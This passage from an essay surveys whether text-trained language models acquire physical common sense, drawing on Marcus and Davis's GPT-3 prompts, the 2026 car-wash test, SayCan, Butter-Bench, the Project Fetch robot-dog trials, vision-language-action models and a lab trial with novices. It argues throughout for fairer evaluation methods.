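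Textbooks had explained this long before LeCun's remark. OpenStax's free textbook *University Physics* (2016) works through a 50-kilogram crate on the bed of an accelerating truck, also with a coefficient of 0.4. Friction can supply up to 196 newtons. The crate needs 100 newtons to keep up with the truck at 2 metres per second squared, so it stays put, but it needs 250 newtons at 5 metres per second squared, so it slides. A reader still has to take the small step of realising that a table is like the bed of a truck.

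*From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, says of LeCun's example that GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease a year later". It includes no transcript, though the claim is easy to believe. In August 2024, GPT-4o gave Rothschild a sensible answer to a similar question, about a roll of toilet paper on a sloping table. But both models had also learned from images, so their success doesn't refute a claim about learning from text alone. An answer from GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, would be better evidence.

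### Marcus and Davis's prompts

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of failures by GPT-2, a text-only model. He wrote the beginning of each passage and GPT-2 continued it. In one, somebody put two trophies on a table and added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In another, a water bottle broke and the water came out, and GPT-2 wrote that this left "roughly 6-8 drops of beer". Marcus concluded that training on huge amounts of text had produced only superficial and unreliable knowledge.

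In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried nine of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3, also trained only on text. He counted between five and seven correct answers, depending on how strictly he graded them. The model now got the trophies right and gave Greek as the language of someone who grew up in Mykonos. The two clear failures were both about the physical world. One was the broken bottle, and the other was about keys that somebody had left in a pub before going home, which the model placed in the person's purse. Alexander thought the wording of the keys prompt suggested that the keys had moved. When he asked a similar question directly, the model correctly answered that the keys were still on the table in the bar.

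By then Marcus had published a second list with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who wrote most of the Winograd schemas. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 157 tests of the original GPT-3, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis had first tried their prompts on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3 and dropped those it handled well, without recording how many. They therefore call their totals "essentially meaningless" and warn against using the prompts to measure progress.

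Alexander reran six of the failures and scored the newer model 4.5 out of 6. For a dining table wider than the doorway, the 2020 model's solution was to saw the door in half, while the newer model's was to remove the table's legs. The newer model also no longer treated a teaspoon of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice as a deadly poison. It got half credit for its answer about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court.

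Alexander argued that critics keep naming tasks that supposedly require real intelligence, and that a bigger model of the same kind solves them within a year or two. He expected this to continue. He accepted that Marcus might still be right that such models lack something people have, but said none of Marcus's examples had shown it.

### Davis and Marcus's reply

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, answered on 7 June by rerunning almost their whole list on the newer text-davinci-002, including prompts the old model had got right. Of 80 prompts, each run once, the new model succeeded on 40 (50%, up from 45%), failed on 32 (40%, down from 45%) and gave flawed answers to 8 (10%, as before). They accepted that it was less bizarre, kept to the subject and made subtler mistakes, but under strict grading they saw only a slight improvement.

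They also found at least one problem that GPT-3 had solved in 2020 but the newer model got wrong. Asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven, but the newer model answered five. Davis and Marcus said that Alexander had been "tipping the scales" by retesting only problems an earlier model had failed, because this could reveal improvement but not deterioration. They added that models tend to improve on whatever their developers measure, and that nobody was checking whether each new version still solved every problem an older one had solved.

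The objection is even stronger than they made it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail a prompt once and pass it the next time. If pᵢ is the chance that a model passes prompt i, then the share of its failures that the same model would be expected to pass on a second try is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

If the model has a 50% chance of passing each prompt, this comes to 50%, so half of the failures would disappear without any improvement in the model. If the model always passes some prompts and never passes the others, none of the failures would disappear.

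The 2020 results varied a lot with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0, GPT-3's answer was to saw the door in half, but at 0.7 it was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis graded as a success. On a prompt in which somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 did well at temperature 0, but at 0.7 its text turned to the founding of a cremation association. GPT-3 had therefore passed at least two of Alexander's six "failures" at one of the two temperatures.

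Temperature also complicates Davis and Marcus's comparison, because their 2020 total combines results from both settings, while in 2022 they used only 0.7. Their published grades allow a closer comparison on the first 21 prompts that they ran at both settings in 2020 and again in 2022. These prompts are about biology and everyday physics.

| Model | Temperature | Successes out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
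| GPT-3, 2020 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 0.7 | 2 |
| text-davinci-002, 2022 | 0.7 | 8 |

At the same temperature, the number of successes rose from two to eight, a much bigger improvement than in the overall totals. But the old model did better still at temperature 0. Part of the reason may be that longer answers have more chances to go wrong. When a restaurant forgot to bring a spoon for the soup, text-davinci-002 sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one, but failed because it added that a fork might work. The other sampling settings also differed between the two years.

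It is hard to say how much the model improved on these physical prompts between 2020 and 2022. It is clearer that GPT-3 often had the relevant knowledge in 2020 but didn't always use it. Neither the 2020 model nor the 2022 model was trained on images, so the knowledge must have come from text.

### What would count against the critics

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied separately to Alexander. He agreed that the new models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". The models had seen more word sequences, and OpenAI might have trained them on the published examples. Marcus thought they still lacked cognitive models of the world, and offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4.

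That bet would be hard to lose, because two experts with a free day could probably find many failures in almost any system. A system's failure rate on new questions is more informative, and Marcus thought GPT-4 might produce fewer "absolute howlers per attempt". In his later post *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus accepts that developers have fixed many individual mistakes, but still attributes the remaining ones to a lack of world models. A mistake is weak evidence that a model lacks a world model if fixing it is no evidence that the model has one.

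Some failures also come from the way the question is worded. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step." GPT-3 answered that someone must bury the cow and a new one must be born, which takes nine months. But when Davis asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, GPT-3 answered no. The first question assumes that the cow will come back, and GPT-3 answered it without correcting that assumption. Davis describes these examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and left out about ten correct answers about another story.

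*From GPT-4 to AGI* says that GPT-4 solved the problems Marcus posed for GPT-3, but does not report how many. Since GPT-4 also learned from images, even a perfect score would not show that text alone was enough.

### Gears and eggs

In early 2023, LeCun posted a puzzle about a row of meshed gears. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so a gear's direction depends only on whether it is an odd or an even number of places from the gear being turned. After GPT-4 solved this, LeCun offered a reworded version with seven gears in a ring, each meshing with the gears on either side, and asked which way gear 7 turns if gear 3 turns clockwise.

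The rule for a row gives clockwise, because gear 7 is four places away. But it is three places away if you count the other way round the ring, which gives anticlockwise. Both can't be true, so the gears are stuck, and the question, like the one about Sally's cow, makes a false assumption, in this case that the gears can turn. Any ring with an odd number of gears is stuck for the same reason, while a ring with an even number turns freely.

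In one widely shared exchange, GPT-4 correctly answered the puzzle about a ring of gears after a user told it to think step by step and added that the person asking was LeCun, who doubted the power of such systems. This shows that GPT-4 could solve the puzzle, but not how often it would, or how many other prompts people tried first. A better test would vary the number of gears and sometimes leave a gap in the ring. A model that had only learned that the puzzle has a catch would then answer that the gears are stuck even when they can turn.

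Defenders of language models also chose examples. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, asked GPT-4 for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The earlier model behind ChatGPT had suggested balancing the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 proposed putting the book at the bottom, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three grid, laying the laptop on the eggs, and then adding the bottle and the nail.

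The stacking answer is better evidence about text than most GPT-4 results, because Bubeck and colleagues used an early version that had not been trained on images. Spreading the laptop's weight over nine eggs is a good idea, and hardly anyone can have written about stacking these particular objects. But this is a single answer, and Bubeck and colleagues chose it as an illustration. Eggs also roll, so the stack might still fall if someone followed the instructions.

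Bubeck and colleagues tried to prevent GPT-4 from relying on memorised examples. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* explains that they set a well-known test of reasoning about beliefs in "a situation that does not exist on the web". In their version, somebody moves a file without Alice knowing, and the model has to say which folder she will look in. GPT-4 and ChatGPT answered correctly, but an earlier model did not. The new setting prevents a model from copying an old answer word for word, though it could still recognise the plot.

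### Walk or drive?

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted a question he had asked four chatbots. He had told them he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Four days later, Felix Wunderlich published the first large test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026), on the blog of Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 of the 53 chose "drive" on a single run. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, 33 were never right, and five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4.

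With ten runs, the models were right in 106 of the 530 answers, or 20%, about the same rate as 11 out of 53. Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse", but only the standard for passing was higher. Ten runs are also few enough that a model with 80% accuracy would get all ten right about one time in nine.

The survey company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Nearly everyone knows that a car has to be at the car wash, so most of the others were presumably careless or misread the question. Perhaps some thought the question was whether such a short trip is worth driving. A model's wrong answer may likewise not mean that it lacks this knowledge. Correct answers can also be misleading. On its one correct run, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

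The models clearly had the necessary knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Heejin Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question with the car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of several conditions. Without extra instructions, Claude always recommended walking. But when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, Claude corrected itself 95% of the time. Claude still had to know what was wrong with walking, although the follow-up question nearly gives the answer away.

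Saying where the car was helped only a little. Claude was right 30% of the time when given a profile of a user called Sarah, who was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. Without the profile, but with an instruction to state the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. In all 17 of those correct answers, the task Claude wrote down was mainly about moving the car, while in the three wrong ones it was about moving the person. With both the profile and the instruction, Claude was right 95% of the time.

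This improvement was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given the instruction on its own. When it was part of a longer set of instructions, like those in commercial products, Claude was right in none of 20 trials with one set and 6 of 20 with another.

By May 2026, results depended heavily on whether a model reasoned before answering. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks (2026) ran a slightly different wording 51 times across many chatbots and counted 21 clear failures. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with reasoning off, and all but 5.4 passed with it on. Mistral's default model had been right in two of three modes in March, but its replacement gave no correct answer in any of them. Horrocks ran each configuration only once, so some of these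 changes may be due to chance.

Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said that people could no longer use the puzzle to fool models because "It's been learned" (IBM, *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*). Horrocks's results show that some models still got it wrong in May. Models that correctly answer "drive" may have learned only the answer to this famous question.

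### When the car isn't needed

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model can get the car wash question right just because it tends to answer "drive". One way to test for this is to ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that understands why the car matters should answer "walk".

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of practical questions on this principle. One question in each pair has an unstated requirement, which a small edit removes in the other, for example by changing a couch that needs moving into a lamp. They kept only pairs for which at least four of five human raters agreed on each answer. The table shows how often the July 2026 versions of some of the models chose the more demanding option, such as driving. The last column gives the difference between the two kinds of question in percentage points, so a model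 that always chose the more demanding option would score zero.

| | Trained on images | Chosen when needed | Chosen when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | very probably not | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | no | 87% | 24% | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | yes | 80% | 39% | 41 |
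| Human raters | – | 96% | 10% | 87 |

DeepSeek's model did best of the ten models Li and colleagues tested, and about as well as the human raters, although it was very probably trained on text alone. So a lack of images doesn't explain the other models' failures. Claude Opus 4.6 would have come first on the original kind of question, but it often answered as if there were a requirement when there was none.

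Many of the pairs have little to do with physical objects, and models still struggled most with questions like the original car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. On those questions, the ten models chose the demanding option an average of 73% of the time when it was needed, compared with at least 92% on every other kind. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they said "drive" only 46% of the time. If developers had trained their models on the car wash question, that training had not generalized very far to similar questions.

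Li and colleagues also measured the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for driving grew with distance for a trip to a coffee shop, and it grew in much the same way for a trip to the car wash, but from a higher starting point. Six of the seven models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car made "drive" more likely but did not override the short distance, although it should have decided the answer at any distance. The models had evidently learned from their training that washing a car is related to having it there, but not that the car must be there.

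### Making a rerun fair

Once an example becomes famous, later models may be trained on the question, along with hundreds of comments explaining the answer. Bender and Koller's bear example has been public since 2020, so it has the same problem. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or repeated one from that data. Alexander tried to deal with this by testing a similar question of his own alongside each of Marcus's, which is better than only repeating the originals. The new questions need to differ in more than names and numbers, or a model may still match them to the originals.

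Critics looking for failures and defenders looking for successes can nearly always find some. To learn whether models have improved, researchers need to write the questions before seeing any answers, then run the old and new models several times at the same settings, including on questions the old one got right. They also need to choose the grader carefully. When Li and colleagues told an AI grader about the unstated requirement, it marked wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers in cases where the requirement no longer applied.

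LeCun's table example would be easy to test with pairs of questions. In one question, someone could gently slide a tray with a mug on it, and in the other they could snatch the tray away. Some pairs could give numbers, such as accelerations of 2 and 6 metres per second squared with a friction coefficient of 0.4. A model that has learned only that objects move with whatever they are standing on would get half of the questions wrong. Testing LeCun's claim would also require a model that had learned only from text.

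## Whether knowledge from text can guide physical action

In all of these tests, a correct answer is just text. Researchers have also used language models to direct robots and to advise people doing practical work, where a correct answer helps only if the robot or person can act on it.

### How SayCan turns a plan into movement

An early example is SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. It connected PaLM, the text-only Google model that had learned the typical colours of objects, to a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper.

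A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that can't operate one. SayCan therefore lets PaLM choose only from a list of short skills that the robot has already learned, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". It works like this:

1. PaLM receives the request and gives each skill's name a probability of being the next step in a sensible reply.
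2. A second network receives the robot's camera image and estimates the chance that the robot would succeed at each skill right now.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
4. The program adds the name of that skill to PaLM's text, and the cycle repeats until the best choice is "done".

In symbols, the score of a skill is

p(name | request, steps so far) × p(success | camera image, name)

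Suppose the robot has just heard about the spill and there is no sponge in view. With numbers made up for illustration, the scores might be:

| Skill | Useful next step (PaLM) | Would succeed now (second network) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Find an apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

PaLM alone would have told the robot to pick up a sponge that wasn't there.

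Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 requests in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. People judged whether each plan was right and whether the robot carried it out. In the mock kitchen, 84% of the plans were right and the robot completed 74% of the requests, compared with 81% and 60% in the real kitchen. The change of room affected the robot's execution much more than its planning. When the team added drawers, the plans for all 21 requests were right, but the robot completed only a third of them.

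The system needed both parts to work well. Without the second network, the share of right plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. On requests that depended on the current situation, such as what the robot was already holding, the share fell from 64% to 18%. Without a language model to plan, the robot completed at most 9% of the requests. Switching to FLAN, a weaker language model, lowered the same robot's completion rate from 74% to 61%.

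PaLM could use what it had learned from text to infer, for example, that someone who had just exercised would prefer water and an apple to soda and chips. It played no part in seeing the apple or closing the gripper. The robot learned its movements by imitating demonstrations, and the second network learned by trial and error in a simulator. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that RT-1, a controller Google built soon afterwards for similar work, learned from about 130,000 recorded attempts by 13 robots.

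### Passing the butter

Many robotics companies still use one model to decide what to do and another to control the motors. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, tested only the decision-making. The robot was a small wheeled base with a camera and no arms. Six models steered it with simple commands, such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on a map, taking a photo or sending a message. Three people did the same tasks through the same controls, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand.

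The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. Each model tried each task five times.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| Work out which one contains butter | 40 | 43 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20 | 10 | 67 |
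| Plan a long route in short stages | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40 | 27 | 100 |
| All tasks | 40 | 27 | 95 |

The robot needed no dexterity, and people succeeded with the same controls, so the hardware doesn't explain the models' failures. Some of the failures resemble those on written spatial problems. When planning a route, models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the target and ignored the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 turned 45 degrees right and then 90 degrees left twice, ending up 135 degrees to the left of its starting direction. It then wrote "I'm lost!" and gave up.

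Other failures had little to do with space. The training text for all of these models surely mentioned that people leave their desks, but none of the models asked where the missing user was. As with the car wash, they had the relevant fact and didn't apply it. They were also trained on images, so a lack of pictures can't be the reason. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for robotics, did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27%), against 12 of 30 (40%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference is only four successes, and Gemini ER may be based on a smaller model.

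### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's experiments with a four-legged robot further show what a model can do when it controls a robot by writing code. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 contest between two teams of four Anthropic employees, one with Claude and one without. None of them were robotics experts. Each team had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally without human steering. The Claude team completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the dog's sensors, where the other team believed some wrong information online and eventually got a hint from the organisers. Neither team's dog could fetch the ball by itself.

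*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the tasks without a team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. Opus took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete four tasks that had taken the Claude team 181 minutes and the other team 361. Anthropic was testing its own product, with only two human teams and three Opus runs, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

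Opus still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. With some practice, people using the hand controller could nudge the ball home, because they saw it drift off course and adjusted their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the dog was capable of it.

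Opus did best where the job was mostly programming, a skill that text records directly. The manufacturer's software already handled walking, and Ilie and colleagues note that none of the tasks involved low-level control and that the improvement since 2025 didn't come from a concerted effort to make Claude better at robotics. A model can evidently apply general training to an unfamiliar machine if the machine accepts code and someone else has already programmed it to move.

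### How much robot data movement takes

Developers now often build models that control a robot arm directly by taking a model trained on text and images from the web and training it further to produce motor commands. These are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. RT-2, the first VLA, wrote robot movements as text tokens. Some later VLAs can clean homes they have never been in, according to Kadam and Parsa. A model in Physical Intelligence's π series folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Training it on its own attempts and expert corrections as well as demonstrations roughly halved its failure rate on the hardest of these jobs and more than doubled its speed.

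These abilities required a lot of physical data in addition to the web data. Most of the figures below come from Kadam and Parsa, and the last comes from a July 2026 paper cited in *XPolicyLab* (2026).

| Model | Physical training data |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 970,000 recorded robot attempts |
| π0 | about 10,000 hours of robot data |
| LingBot-VLA | about 20,000 hours of robot data |
| GR00T N1.7 | 20,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint |
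| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 hours of robot data |

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and Xiaomi's model learned from more than six times that much physical activity. LingBot-VLA kept improving as its developers increased its data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, so it had not reached its limit with the smaller amounts.

These amounts roughly measure what text left out. If books had taught the models how to move, developers wouldn't need to pay people to steer robots for thousands of hours. But the totals also reflect how slowly the models learn and how many tasks and robots they have to cover. ACT, an earlier system that wasn't built on a language model, learned delicate two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations each. Some of the data also teaches a model about a particular robot's body, which no existing book could describe.

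An experiment with a later π model, π0.5, gives a better idea of what web data contributes. Its developers trained versions without certain kinds of data and tested them in homes the model had never seen. Performance depended heavily on data from other robots and other places. Web data mainly helped with objects that weren't in the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. However, π0.5 was built on a model that had already learned from web data, so the experiment measured only the benefit of adding more of it during robot training.

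Language can also help a robot use the physical data it has. When researchers trained OpenVLA to write out its plan, the next subtask and the positions of objects before moving, its success rate rose by 28 percentage points without any new robot data. But attaching an untrained motor-control network to a model can damage what the model learned from the web, unless developers prevent the new network's errors from changing the original model.

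A model that knows exactly what to do might also react too late. Large models usually produce an output only a few times a second, while a robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. Most VLAs for handling objects therefore produce a batch of future commands at once. If a model runs three times a second, a glass that slips just after the camera takes an image can fall about half a metre before the model receives the next image.

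### Advice to people at a laboratory bench

A model can also direct a person, who already has physical skills. Collins's laser builders couldn't learn their craft from papers, but a model, unlike a paper, can answer questions. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks. On the text-only part of a benchmark about practical problems in virology, OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

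Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models would help beginners do the work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet without any AI tools. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with laboratory equipment but no instructions. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the results.

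| | Troubleshooting test, 2025 | Trial with novices, 2025 (published 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked the questions | experts who wrote the test | beginners in the middle of a task |
| What counted as success | a right answer | a finished result at the bench |
| With a model | o3 scored twice as high as experts | 5.2% completed the three main tasks |
| Comparison | expert virologists | 6.6% with the internet only |

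Only four people with models and five without them completed all three main tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would do so. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times was consistent with the data. People with models also got further through the tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

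Some of the results fit the most obvious explanation, that the models contained the necessary knowledge but text couldn't teach the participants the manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than text. But growing cells was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, and 55% of the participants without models managed it, compared with 69% of those with them. These novices learned a practical skill from the internet, though not necessarily from its text.

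*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later analysed conversations and notebooks from one of the tasks and found that the models themselves had given bad advice. Before the manual work, participants had to make some choices by analysing written data alone. By the original count, 56 people in the model group had chosen the right materials, but many of them had asked for both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the manual work with choices that could have succeeded. Of those, 12 succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the 56. The 29 may have been unusually capable, and more than half of them still failed, so practical skill probably mattered too.

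The experts' questions were also easier to answer because an expert knows which details to include, while a beginner may leave out the one that would reveal the mistake. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse with poorly written prompts, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit. However, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reported in September 2026 that scientists used AI heavily but still got less help from it in the laboratory.

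### The argument from missing robots

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun again contrasted self-driving cars with teenagers, who learn to drive in a few hours, and said that no robot can do a task without training for it. He concluded from these shortcomings that AI understands language far better than it understands the real world, as reported by 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

This inference is reasonable only if a system that understood the physical world would quickly learn to drive and do chores. The lack of such systems could have other causes. Perhaps robots' hands aren't good enough, their models are too slow, or they have too little data about movement.

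Poor hardware probably explains less of robots' difficulty with physical tasks than it seems to. Much of the training data for VLAs comes from people operating robots remotely, so the hardware can do those tasks when a person controls it. People also steered the butter robot and the robot dog successfully. These results suggest that software is the main obstacle for many chores, though they don't show that a gripper with no sense of touch could hold a wet glass safely. Sharrock and colleagues add that for jobs such as unloading a dishwasher, the limit in 2025 was the model controlling the motors, not the one doing the reasoning. A smarter language model wouldn't have helped much with those jobs.

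A shortage of training data is a better explanation, but it supports part of LeCun's point. If a robot needs tens of thousands of hours of movement data because it couldn't learn to move from web data, then text was not enough for learning that ability. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says that to pick up a coffee mug, a robot has to deal with the shape of the scene, the motion of its hand and the contact with the mug.

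The comparison with teenagers, though, is better evidence for LeCun's broader claim that current methods learn inefficiently from any kind of data than for a limit specific to text. Developers train self-driving cars on enormous amounts of recorded driving, so reliance on text can't explain the cars' slow learning. Teenagers also bring about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving to their few hours in a car.

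Defenders of language models can also reply that much valuable work, such as writing programs or checking contracts, doesn't require a body. ABC News notes that AI assistants are already changing office work. But some desk work consists of telling other people what to do with their hands. Even if a laboratory has trained technicians to handle the pipettes, the model still has to choose the right materials before they start.
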